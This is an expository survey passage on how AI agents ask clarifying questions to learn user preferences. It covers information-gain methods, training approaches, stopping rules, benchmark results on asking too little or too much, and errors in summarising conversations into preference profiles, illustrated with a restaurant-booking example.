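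The list of profiles may also omit the true one. If Mara uses a wheelchair and cares most about a step-free entrance, none of the four profiles describes her. Their probabilities still add up to 100% after every answer, so the agent can become confident in a profile that is wrong. BED-LLM reduces this risk by generating new hypotheses at every turn, and its film questions always offered "none of the above". *INFOGATHERER* works with a fixed set of answers and can't add one. An agent could also ask a probing question, such as "Is there anything that would rule a place out?", to find a preference that nobody has mentioned yet. But the agent can't list the possible answers in advance, so it can't easily calculate what such a question is worth.

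The question that is most informative in theory may be hard for people to answer. Handa and colleagues limited each option to two features because this best balanced information against mental effort in early trials. Expected information gain already penalises confusing questions for their unreliable answers, but only if the model predicts the confusion.

The method also looks just one question ahead. Asking whether this is a date or a work dinner might reveal little about Mara's priorities but lead to a much better second question. Planning whole sequences takes far more computation, and even the one-step version is slow. With Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM took about two and a half hours to play 100 animal games, compared with 26 minutes when the model simply wrote its own questions. Training can do most of this computation before the conversation begins.

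### Training a model to ask

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model, Mistral 7B Instruct, on the best of its own conversations. GPT-4 read the profile of an invented person and wrote an ideal reply to a request from that person. The small model, which couldn't see the profile, held ten short conversations with a simulated respondent. The researchers kept the conversation that made GPT-4's reply most probable, trained the model on the conversations they kept, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the model's replies won 72% of comparisons with the original model's.

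A model trained only on questions may lose the ability to answer and keep asking instead. Andukuri and colleagues avoided this by also training the model on its own final replies. When they used ideal replies written by GPT-4 instead, the model began to invent details, probably because those replies used facts that had not come up in the conversation.

Reinforcement learning can reward a question for what happens several turns later. This matters because a question doesn't complete any task by itself, so a judge who sees only one reply will often prefer an answer based on guesses. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore simulated the next few turns after each candidate reply, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and scored the resulting conversation:

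reward = task success − length penalty + engagement rating

The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, up to a limit. In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about such details before writing any code. The code scored higher for immediate helpfulness, but the questions scored much higher when later turns were included.

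Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and had 201 people write a document with an assistant. Compared with the original, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with a version that was instructed to ask questions but not trained this way, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

The trained model also asked more often when it didn't need to. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One remedy is to teach the model when a question improves the final answer. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes an earlier method that scores clarifying questions (those that resolve an ambiguity in something already said) by how accurate the final answer is in a simulated conversation.

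In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations before training the agent. They removed details from 4,680 complete requests made by users of a commercial assistant. Another model, which could see the missing details, proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated respondent answered them. This produced a map of possible conversations. Each question was scored on the details it revealed immediately plus the average score of the conversations that could follow it, minus a penalty for every extra turn. Training then favoured questions that scored higher than the alternatives at the same point.

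The trained model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, elicited missing information on over 88% of vague requests without asking too much about complete ones. In a sample of real requests, untrained models had asked about fewer than 11% of the incomplete ones. Much of that gain could come from learning to ask questions at all. The per-question reward is meant to teach the harder skill of asking useful ones.

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, made expected information gain part of the reward, so that a model could learn to ask informative questions without calculating it each time. The reward also included a term for guessing correctly within three turns. Training more than doubled the success of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at Twenty Questions, and the trained model was 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct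 improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants, so stronger models may have less to gain.

All four training methods used simulated respondents or, in the game, a model that knew the answer. A model can therefore learn habits that work only on simulations. For example, the questioning model attributed made-up preferences to its respondents, and the respondents did not object.

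### When to stop asking

An agent can stop asking questions too early or too late. Hartmann and colleagues measured both errors in a simulated medical interview, where the model had to decide after each answer whether to commit to a diagnosis or continue. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct committed to a wrong answer at a rate of 36.1% and continued when it already had enough information at a rate of 10.6%. After training on Twenty Questions, these rates were 33.4% and 11.7%. For the 14B model, the rate of wrong commitments rose slightly, from 20.7% to 22.2%. Learning to ask good questions evidently did little to teach either model when to stop.

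The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions, such as the five in BED-LLM's film test, but some people's preferences take longer to find out than others'. A confidence threshold lets the number of questions vary from person to person. *INFOGATHERER* stops when its confidence in one answer reaches 85%, and gives no answer if that hasn't happened after 15 turns. This works only if the confidence reflects how likely the answer is to be right. A competing method in the same tests judged its confidence partly by whether its repeated answers agreed, but agreement can increase without the model having learned anything new. With GPT-5 nano on legal cases, that method took 9.4 turns on average and succeeded 27.2% of the time, while *INFOGATHERER* took 5.9 turns and succeeded 66.5% of the time.

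Even with accurate probabilities, whether to ask again depends on what is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that Mara cares most about price and a 30% chance that she cares most about distance. It has to choose between a cheap restaurant far away and an expensive one nearby. The right choice is worth 50 points to her and the wrong one 30. If the agent picks the cheap restaurant now, the expected value is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30, or 44 points. If it asks first and she answers correctly, she gets 50. Asking adds 6 points, so the agent should ask if that outweighs the time and annoyance of answering. Once the agent is 95% sure, asking adds only 1 point.

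If the two restaurants differed by 2 points instead of 20, the question would be worth 0.6 points at 70% confidence. If the wrong choice could set off an allergy and lose her 1,000 points, the question would be worth 10 points even at 99% confidence. No single confidence threshold suits all these cases. Expected information gain doesn't account for how much a wrong choice matters either, since a reliable answer at 70% confidence yields 0.88 bits however many points are at stake. The agent should also count later decisions that the answer would improve, as in the flight-booking example from Wang and colleagues.

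A question is worth asking only if different people would answer it differently. In the GATE experiment, participants' judgements of a test case had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, where an even split between yes and no would be 1 bit. Participants usually disagreed enough for asking to be useful, but on some cases nearly everyone agreed, and a sensible guess would have worked as well as asking.

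The burden is harder to measure. Li and colleagues suggest counting the words a person types, and also had participants rate the mental demand from 1 to 7. Wu and colleagues penalise longer conversations, and Zhang and colleagues deduct a fixed amount for each turn. These measures can give different results, because a short question about something unfamiliar may take more thought than a long chat about last night's dinner. Participants in the GATE experiment found it especially easy to label examples and answer yes-or-no questions. An agent that treats every question as equally demanding may ask Mara one broad, difficult question when she would rather have answered three easy ones.

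## Where question-asking fails

An agent with clear instructions to find out what Mara wants can still go wrong in five ways. It can book a table without asking her anything. It can ask something too general, such as "Do you have any preferences?" It can ask about her budget again after she has said that price comes first. It can ask about things that don't affect the choice, such as her favourite wine when every restaurant nearby serves it. It can also stop too early, before it has learned about distance, or too late, long after she has told it everything. One conversation often contains several of these mistakes, but they need different remedies. For example, an instruction to ask more questions would help an agent that asks none, but it would make an agent that repeats itself more annoying.

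### Asking too little

For PrefDisco, Li and colleagues took 100 problems from each of ten benchmarks, ranging from competition mathematics to everyday social reasoning. They paired each problem with ten invented people who wanted the answer explained in different ways. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and were instructed to find out the person's preferences first.

The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, which can't cover much of a profile with 23 entries. In 61 combinations of model and benchmark, 29.0% of the total, performance was worse after a conversation than in the baseline. This figure supersedes the 42.6% that Li and colleagues reported in a workshop version with 22 models. Even the best result, by Gemini 2.0 Flash on one set of competition problems, closed only 40% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle condition.

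In one conversation, the flower arranger from Hanoi wanted help with percentages. Claude 3.5 Haiku first asked whether she would like a step-by-step solution or guidance on how to approach the problem, and she replied, "Step by step." It then asked her to confirm the percentages in the problem. She did, and it solved the problem without learning that she wanted pictures, gardening analogies and a chance to try things herself. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge gave this answer 2.56, the baseline answer 2.82 and the oracle answer, which compared the students to flowers in a bouquet, 4.06. The drop from 2.82 to 2.56 could be noise, since the judge raised its mark for "real-world connection" from 1 to 3 even though both answers were plain algebra. The gap between 2.56 and 4.06 is much less likely to be noise.

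Models that asked more questions tended to produce answers better suited to the respondent (a correlation of 0.445). To test whether asking more would improve the answers, Li and colleagues made the models ask exactly two, four or eight questions. The extra questions helped with social reasoning, but the answers to mathematics and materials science problems became less well suited to the respondent.

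Newer models still ask few questions unless they are made to. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine web-browsing agents, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A simulated respondent read the full instructions for a task, such as comparing products or booking a stay, and requested it in the words of a particular person, such as a retired person with little technical knowledge, who might leave out a detail or add a condition. The agents met 68.9% of the original requirements when given the original instructions, but 44.1% when given the rewritten requests. Although they could ask up to five times, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked anything in more than 5% of runs on information-finding tasks.

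### Vague questions and bundles of questions

When agents do ask, they often ask about everything at once. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as travel agents. GPT-4o played a traveller who began by giving little more than dates, destinations and a list of things to book. The traveller revealed other wishes only indirectly. Someone who wanted a direct flight, for instance, might say that they kept a packed schedule and liked to spend little time in transit. If a question was too general, the traveller asked for a more specific one. After three turns in a row without a well-aimed question, the traveller volunteered a randomly chosen wish, and the agent got no credit for uncovering it.

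Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most wishes by asking, 26.3% of the total, followed by GPT-4o with 24.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 23.9%. Llama 3.1 8B uncovered 8.1%. Averaged over the models, the answers satisfied everything the traveller wanted about 20% of the time. In these runs, the agent could recommend only one option for each booking. When it could recommend several, Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered 30.7%, so the paper's headline finding that no model reached 30% applies only to the single-option runs. With several options allowed, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 because it had more guesses, even though the share of wishes it uncovered by asking fell to 13.1%.

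Only 24% of Claude Sonnet 4's messages to the traveller asked about a specific wish the traveller had. In one published conversation, Qwen3-32B began planning a trip to San Francisco with a single question about the hotel, the car and the restaurant, which the traveller called too vague. Its next message asked about particular neighbourhoods, parking, types of car and cuisines. The traveller replied that it was reassuring to know their car was well looked after, so the model searched for hotels with parking and eventually picked the best one. DeepSeek-V3 did much worse with a trip to Austin. It asked only how many people were coming, and then chose an unsuitable apartment and car.

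The simulation makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Claude Sonnet 4 twice included airlines in a list of questions. The traveller answered a different question the first time and complained of vagueness the second. When the model asked about airlines alone, the traveller said that United always took good care of them. A real traveller might have mentioned United at the start. The simulated traveller also reveals at most one wish per message, so an agent planning one of the longest trips, with 12 wishes, needs 12 well-aimed messages to uncover them all by asking. It has 20 turns to send those messages and make at least three searches and three recommendations.

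Agents often bundle several questions into one. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with missing details, used a language-model judge to sort problems with the agents' questions into seven categories. The most common was poor question quality, mainly because of bundling. A person who receives a bundled question may answer the easiest part and forget the rest.

### Asking what the agent already knows

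The nine browser agents asked 609 questions. Li and colleagues found that 53% were about a requirement the respondent had already stated, 23% did not concern any requirement, and only 24% were about something the respondent had left out. Some of the repeated questions may have been sensible checks before spending money or sending a message, but they could not reveal the missing requirements.

In CoShop, the shopping test by Saracay and colleagues, GPT-5.2 used 20% of its questions to confirm preferences that people had already stated clearly. One shopper wanted a popular ensemble film from the 1970s or 1980s with a strong adult female lead. GPT-5.2 spent several turns asking how strict each requirement was, including whether an ensemble with one prominent woman would do instead of a strong female lead. It could have learned more by showing the shopper two films and asking which was closer.

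Agents can also repeat themselves in their answers. When a CoShop agent showed an item that matched everything the shopper had mentioned, the shopper always asked for more detail. In 35% of its conversations, GPT-4.1 mini responded at least once by restating the features already discussed.

Unnecessary questions take time, and *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of incomplete software requests, found that irrelevant questions and questions the user can't answer also fill the conversation with information the agent can't use. The study describes a trained questioner that matched GPT-5's results with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1, so about two in five of GPT-5's questions were unnecessary.

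### Overlooking whole subjects

A question can be specific and new but still miss what matters. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in interviews with simulated clients who want a website. A client might ask for a site that searches for stocks and produces reports, without saying how the search should work or what the reports should contain. The researchers wrote full specifications for 101 websites and removed 632 details about how visitors use the site, what it displays and how it looks. These details became the hidden preferences. At each turn, the model could ask one question or end the interview, up to a limit of 20 turns. The client revealed a detail only in response to a relevant question.

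None of the seven models found even a third of the details. Each found about 1% or less of the details about appearance, compared with up to 48% of those about using the site. A client with firm views on colour and layout would therefore get a site designed mostly by guesswork. This uniform result is a little suspicious, though, since GPT-5.2 asked almost 20 questions per interview. The simulated client or the judge may have failed to connect general questions about style with the specific hidden details.

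Jin and colleagues also counted probing questions (about something new) and clarifying questions separately. Every model asked far more probing questions. GPT-5.2, for example, asked 414 probing questions, 22% of which uncovered a hidden detail, and 23 clarifying questions, 4% of which did. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 51% for probing questions and 29% for clarifying ones. The question counts seem to come from a sample, because 101 interviews of almost 20 turns each should contain about 2,000 questions.

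The gap between the two kinds of question may also be partly an artefact of the judge's instructions. The judge had instructions to look for a link to the hidden details in probing questions, but none about clarifying questions. The result is therefore weak evidence that models are bad at clarifying, though it does show that they rarely ask clarifying questions.

### Stopping too early or too late

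Jin and colleagues ran each interview twice, once requiring the model to produce its question directly and once letting it reason step by step first.

| Model | Turns, direct | Details found, direct | Turns, with reasoning | Details found, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 5.7 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 5.5 | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 4.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 8.1 | 11% |
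| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 4.5 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 6.9 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 5.9 | 7% |

With reasoning, all seven models asked useful questions earlier, and a larger share of both their probing and clarifying questions uncovered something. But four models found fewer details overall, because better questions did not make up for shorter interviews. DeepSeek V3.2's interviews were half as long, and the share of details it found fell by 13 percentage points. GPT-5.2 benefited more, finding almost as much in 8 turns as it had in 20 without reasoning.

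GPT-5.2 seems unable to stop asking questions in these interviews, but in CoShop it often stopped too soon, ending 37% of conversations after two turns. The rules probably explain much of the difference. The website interviews allowed one question per turn, while in CoShop GPT-5.2 could ask several at once and typically asked nine in fewer than three turns. Its CoShop instructions also included a reminder that the shopper's attention was limited. The designer's setup of the conversation therefore heavily affects when a model stops, and a result from one test may not carry over to another.

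Models fail in different ways on the same test. The *LHAW* judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while the Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. Across all models, the judge found too little clarification in 26% of trials with questions, and in 48% of those where the agent then failed the task. Task difficulty may explain part of that difference, because harder tasks leave more to clarify.

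*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes early stopping in agents that turn ordinary questions into database queries. A manager who asks for the "best customers" could mean those who spend the most or those who order most often. The agents often identified several such ambiguities but submitted a query before resolving them all. Making them ask a fixed number of questions recovered much of the lost performance but also produced unnecessary questions.

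Models can also ask too many questions, a problem that a test measuring only success can miss. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) presents a score that rewards a model for working out what someone means and deducts points for every extra turn. K2-Think V2 usually reached the right meaning, but it took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to the ideal conversation than GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers.

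### Preferences that questions cannot reveal

Most of these tests assume that people can answer a well-aimed question. Saracay and colleagues object that many people haven't formed a preference for the agent to extract. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects which ground they can walk on safely. Asking how deep they want the tread won't help, so the agent should teach them enough to form a preference.

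CoPref, the model of users behind CoShop, divides the features of a product into three kinds:

- Search features, such as price or size, are ones that a person already has a view on. A question is enough to reveal it.
- Experience features are ones that a person can judge only after seeing examples. Someone may not be able to describe the neckline they like but will recognise it in a picture.
- Credence features require an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell, for example, until somebody tells them how the two fabrics differ.

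The terms come from work in the 1970s by the economists Phillip Nelson, Michael Darby and Edi Karni on how buyers judge quality. They used "credence" for qualities that a buyer could not easily check even after using the product, such as whether a car repair had been necessary. Saracay and colleagues use it for features that people need to learn about before they can have a preference. They also let the categories differ from person to person, because a tailor, for example, would not need fabrics explained. In their sweater study, gender was the only feature that was in the same category for everyone.

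CoShop turns this idea into a test with 100 simulated shoppers for each of three catalogues: clothes, films and books. Each shopper's target is the last item a real customer bought or rated highly. At first, the shopper is aware of only a few of their own preferences. Over at most five turns, the agent can add to these by asking questions, showing items or explaining features, but only if it uses a method that works for the feature. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper chooses one using only the preferences they have formed by then. An agent can therefore recommend the target and still fail if the shopper hasn't learned enough to recognise it.

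None of the five agents scored above 56%. GPT-5.2 reached that figure for clothes, while GPT-4.1 mini did best for films (46%) and books (20%). The other three were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Shoppers ended up aware of at most 54% of their preferences on average. None of the agents explained technical features, so shoppers did not form credence preferences. The agents showed many examples but described them incompletely. Replacing the item descriptions in GPT-4.1 mini's messages with complete ones raised its accuracy from 36% to 46%.

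CoShop probably overstates how often questions fail. It classified features by comparing each customer's past purchases with the catalogue. A feature counted as a search feature if the customer chose it much more often than the catalogue would predict, an experience feature if they chose it about as often as expected, and a credence feature if they avoided it or it was rare. This rule made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers, though readers don't need a technical explanation to name a favourite author. Under the same rule, a question could reveal only about 6 of a garment's 37 relevant features, and fewer than one in ten for films and books. In the study with real people, by contrast, requests for explanations were uncommon and mostly concerned a few features, such as shoulder style. However, CoPref makes the task easier in other ways, since a single example is always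 enough and shoppers never change their minds.

Clarifying questions still suit people who know what they want. An experienced hiker, for example, doesn't need a lesson on treads. In CoShop, GPT-5.2 was about twice as accurate when questions could reveal every preference. But the agent rarely knows in advance whether it is talking to an expert or a beginner, and the same person may be an expert on price and a beginner on fabric. The study with real people suggests asking the question and offering examples or an explanation to anyone who is unsure. Experts can ignore the offer, and most of the participants who took it up could then state a preference.

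*AcCoRD* (2026) provides separate evidence that unformed preferences are harder for agents than unstated ones. It tests five models on simulated shopping and travel planning. Some preferences arise only when the agent mentions something relevant. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates might want them after seeing a shoe that has them. Others cannot be met, such as a colour that is out of stock, so the agent has to find out what the person would accept instead. The models did best on preferences that people had left out, and worst on these two kinds. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all of a person's preferences less than 30% of the time.

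### Why models ask badly

One likely reason models don't ask questions is that developers often train them on people's choices between two replies, which favours an immediate answer over a question. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposed judging a question by the answer it eventually leads to. The researchers used simulated users to respond to each question, then compared the final answers and chose the direct answer if there was a tie.

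The best evidence for this explanation is that models ask more when later turns are rewarded, as Wu and colleagues found with CollabLLM. But the success of this fix doesn't show what caused the problem. The explanation also doesn't account for why some models ask 20 questions, or why the browser agents tend to ask for information they already have.

Personalising the answers in PrefDisco reduced accuracy severely in competition mathematics but not in social reasoning. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics is the cause. They suggest that this training teaches a narrow set of solution methods, which fail when, for instance, the model has to explain a problem to someone who doesn't know calculus. They also suggest that it makes newer models less adaptable in general, but their scores give little support to this. OpenAI trained both o3 and o4-mini with a great deal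 of reinforcement learning, yet o3's average normalised score across the ten benchmarks was −5.3 and o4-mini's was 19.8. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, averaged −5.8.

Models may also lack a plan of what to cover. Experienced interviewers work through the main subjects in order, whereas a chatbot tends to follow up on the last answer. In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a map of the subjects that website projects usually involve and had it use the map to choose each question. The agent uncovered up to 33% more of the hidden details than earlier methods. This fits the finding that models overlook whole subjects, and suggests that some of the problem is poor choice of questions rather than reluctance to ask.

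Reluctance to ask is only part of the problem. Forcing an agent to ask questions seems to help mainly when it has already identified what information is missing. This worked for the database agents, which had already identified the ambiguities. In UserBench, however, allowing more turns did not reliably help, and the longer conversations often became repetitive or wandered off topic. The five models in *AcCoRD* did no better when instructed to consider what they were unsure about before each step. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the performance it lost on the rewritten browser tasks.

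Perfect questions would not be enough either. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra the respondent's profile in PersonaCUABench, but this did not recover the lost performance. Of all the runs with a rewritten request that lost points, 11.2% lost them because the agent stopped where the respondent had asked it to, which the automatic check counted as a failure. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the respondent had asked for but still got it wrong.

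## From conversation to written profile

Once Mara has answered its questions, the agent has to turn her answers into a preference profile. It must extract each preference from her words, judge how strong it is, resolve contradictions, update older entries and make the result short enough to use. A language model often does all of this at once by writing a summary, which makes it hard to trace a wrong entry to its cause.

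### How an answer becomes an entry

Suppose the agent suggests a cheap restaurant half an hour's walk away, and Mara replies, "I'd rather not, but it's fine." To extract a preference from this, the agent has to work out that she means the walk. If it had also said the restaurant was loud, it couldn't be sure whether she disliked the walk or the noise.

Next, the agent has to judge how strongly Mara objects. It could give too much weight to "it's fine" and record that she doesn't mind how far she walks, or too much to "I'd rather not" and record that she refuses to walk for 30 minutes. A faithful entry would be "prefers a shorter walk, but would accept 30 minutes".

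Either mistake can lead the agent to book a worse restaurant for Mara. An agent that thinks she is indifferent to distance might pick the farther of two otherwise identical restaurants, which would lose her 30 points. An agent that thinks she refuses to walk would rule out the cheap restaurant far away, worth 50 points to her, and might book the expensive one nearby, worth 30. Even the faithful entry could be wrong, because some people say "it's fine" out of politeness when they mean no. The agent could check by asking whether she would still walk if the nearby restaurant cost £10 more.

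Contradictions are harder. Mara said that a low bill mattered most, but later she said, "Let's go somewhere really good, never mind the cost." She may have changed her mind, or she may mean only tonight because it's a friend's birthday. In the second case, an agent that always keeps her latest statement would record a lasting preference for expensive restaurants, and one that always keeps her earliest would book somewhere cheap for the birthday. The agent needs to know whether to replace the old entry or add an exception, and often only Mara can tell it.

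Finally, the agent summarises what it has learned. The summary "Mara likes cheap places nearby" is true, but omits that price matters more to her than distance and that she would accept a long walk. An agent that keeps only this summary can't recover the missing information later.

### Preferences found and then lost

Tsaknakis and colleagues published a benchmark in October 2025 that tests whether models can ask questions and then produce a result that fits someone's hidden preferences. It covers four small models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4o serves as both the simulated respondent and the judge. The three settings are Twenty Questions, personalised question answering and personalised summarisation.

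In Twenty Questions, the models had to identify an object from one of five topics, such as animals or landmarks, by asking yes-or-no questions. Averaged over models and topics, the success rate was 82% when the model was given the topic and 40% when it wasn't. For fruit, Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate fell from 90% to 7%. Animals were the exception. Their success rate fell only from 85% to 79%, because most models began with a question such as whether the object was alive.

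In personalised question answering, each respondent had a question, such as where to eat in Mumbai, and one to three hidden preferences. The model could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each turn, it wrote an answer outside the conversation, and the judge checked whether this answer satisfied every preference. If it did, the conversation ended. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the four models.

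| Topic | One preference | Two preferences | Three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Personal finance | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Pet ownership | 86% | 76% | 69% |
| Restaurants when travelling | 83% | 43% | 39% |
| Shopping | 62% | 42% | 32% |
| All topics | 82% | 67% | 62% |

The average decline is no steeper than we would expect if the model satisfied each preference independently. With an 82% chance of satisfying each one, it would satisfy both of two preferences 67% of the time and all of three 55% of the time. The drop was steeper for restaurants, where the success rate almost halved when respondents had a second preference. The rise for personal finance is probably noise, as each topic had only ten respondents.

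In personalised summarisation, the models summarised a news story, encyclopedia article, science paper or patent for a reader with two or three hidden preferences. Average success fell from 77% with two preferences to 70% with three. One reader of a story about an injured dog wanted the medical details, the fundraising and a similar case in Florida. The model asked whether the tone should be clinical or empathetic, and the simulated respondent chose clinical, although its true profile contained nothing about tone. An agent that recorded this answer accurately would lose precision even though it had made no mistake.

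The success rates may overstate how well the models did, because each model had up to ten attempts and only one had to pass. The judge, GPT-4o, was also imperfect. Three Claude models reviewed its judgements of the question-answering task and, by majority vote, judged that it had followed its instructions in 74% of conversations.

In question answering, the models most often lost a preference during the conversation (a reinforcement error) or applied it only in part (a dilution error). Less often, they never uncovered it (an elicitation error) or identified it but ignored it in the final answer (an omission error). Tsaknakis and colleagues group these into process errors, which happen during the conversation (elicitation and reinforcement), and result errors, which appear in the final answer (omission and dilution).

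In Mara's case, the agent might learn that she wants a low bill and then, two turns later, ask whether she would enjoy a tasting menu. Or it might recommend an expensive restaurant because a few of the starters are cheap. Better questions would not prevent either mistake, since the agent already has the information.

Tsaknakis and colleagues see reinforcement errors as a sign that models keep poor track of the conversation, but they did not test the cause or report how often each type occurred. The errors may occur partly because a preference is just one sentence in a long exchange, while a model has strong habits about what a good recommendation looks like. A model can also easily mistake a partly satisfied preference for a fully satisfied one, especially if nothing makes it check its answer against each preference in turn.

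### Errors in summaries of conversations

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) studied the writing step by itself. They had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Human annotators then checked the summaries for ten types of error at two levels. Dialogue-level errors concern who spoke, in what order, and whether the summary covers every turn, while within-turn errors concern what the speakers said.

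The researchers also tested whether other models could detect eight of these error types. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed summaries that a model flagged and the share of sound ones that it passed. Guessing would score 50%. The table includes an invented example of how each error could change Mara's profile.

| Error | Possible effect on Mara's profile | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
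|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue level** | | | |
| Missed turn | Her remark about distance is missing | 83% | 60% |
| Wrong order | A wish she withdrew looks current | 78% | 73% |
| Wrong speaker | The agent's suggestion of sushi becomes her wish | 71% | 73% |
| Speech presented as fact | "The restaurant is overpriced", when this is only her opinion | 78% | 57% |
| Assumed identity | A guess about her age or background shapes the profile | not tested | not tested |
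| **Within a turn** | | | |
| Wrong link | She wants cheap wine instead of a cheap meal | 69% | 54% |
| Changed meaning | "I'd rather not" becomes "refuses" | 55% | 52% |
| Invented statement | She asked for parking | 63% | 65% |
| Invented explanation | She wants a low bill because she has lost her job | 73% | 73% |
| Missed detail | "Unless it's raining" is missing | not tested | not tested |

Of the 192 summaries, 70.3% contained at least one hallucination, something the conversation did not support. Hallucinations within a turn appeared in 62% of the summaries, and mistakes about speakers or their order in 24%. The summariser skipped at least one whole turn in 29.7% of cases and presented what a speaker said as fact in 20.8%. It left out some detail in 73.4%, but this standard was extremely strict, because a good summary should leave things out. The annotators found no assumptions about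 identity, perhaps because the speakers were called only "Human" and "Assistant".

Different types of error tended to occur in different places. Missed turns mostly came from the middle of the conversation. In an interview about preferences, that could be where the most specific answers are, between the general opening questions and the goodbyes. Invented material mostly appeared at the end of the summary, where the summariser tended to add its own comment. Speech presented as fact was most common at the beginning, because people often open by explaining why they are asking.

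Another common mistake in the summaries was to put the details of a person's request before the clarifying question that had prompted them. A reader of Mara's profile might then think she had brought up quiet restaurants herself, when she had only chosen "quiet" from a list. This matters because people may well care more about things they raise unprompted.

A missed turn lowers a profile's recall, while a wrong speaker or an invented statement lowers its precision. A changed meaning may affect neither score. If the true profile contains "prefers a short walk" and the agent wrote "refuses to walk", a lenient judge could count the two as a match. Models were also worst at detecting changed meanings, doing barely better than chance. Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the models were more lenient about changes in meaning than the study's fairly strict annotators. A second model can therefore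 help find missed turns, at least if it is GPT-5, but it is little help in catching mistakes about how strong a preference is.

The frequencies may not hold for preference profiles. The summariser is an older model, and it was told to give the main topics of general chats. Telling a model to record every preference would probably reduce omissions, but it might also lead the model to invent entries.

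### Why long conversations make this worse

An agent usually learns preferences one at a time, and models handle information worse when it arrives this way. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages supply the numbers.

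The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, performance was 39% lower when the pieces of an instruction arrived over several turns than when the models received the original instruction. When the same pieces came together in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

One cause is that models answer too early and then build on their own guesses. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes cases in which a model invented a detail in an early turn and carried it through to a wrong final answer. Suppose Mara asks for "somewhere nice" and the agent assumes she means smart. It suggests three smart restaurants, and she then says price matters most. Mara never used the word "smart", but it now appears throughout the transcript and could easily end up in her profile.

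Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this cause with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In finished conversations, they kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, the gain was 0.069, or 0.068 when they repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies. The content of the replies therefore did some harm, apart from any effect of their length.

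The harm was concentrated in particular replies. Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but at least one improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so some improvements may be luck. Deleting everything the agent has said would also work poorly in preference interviews, because an answer like "yes, the second one" means nothing without the agent's question.

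The simulated users may be partly responsible. According to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), they do not correct a model's wrong assumptions, so its interpretation drifts further from what they want. The researchers recovered a substantial part of the loss by adding a program that rewrites the user's messages to make their intent explicit. Mara would probably help the agent by objecting to three smart restaurants, but a more passive person might not object.

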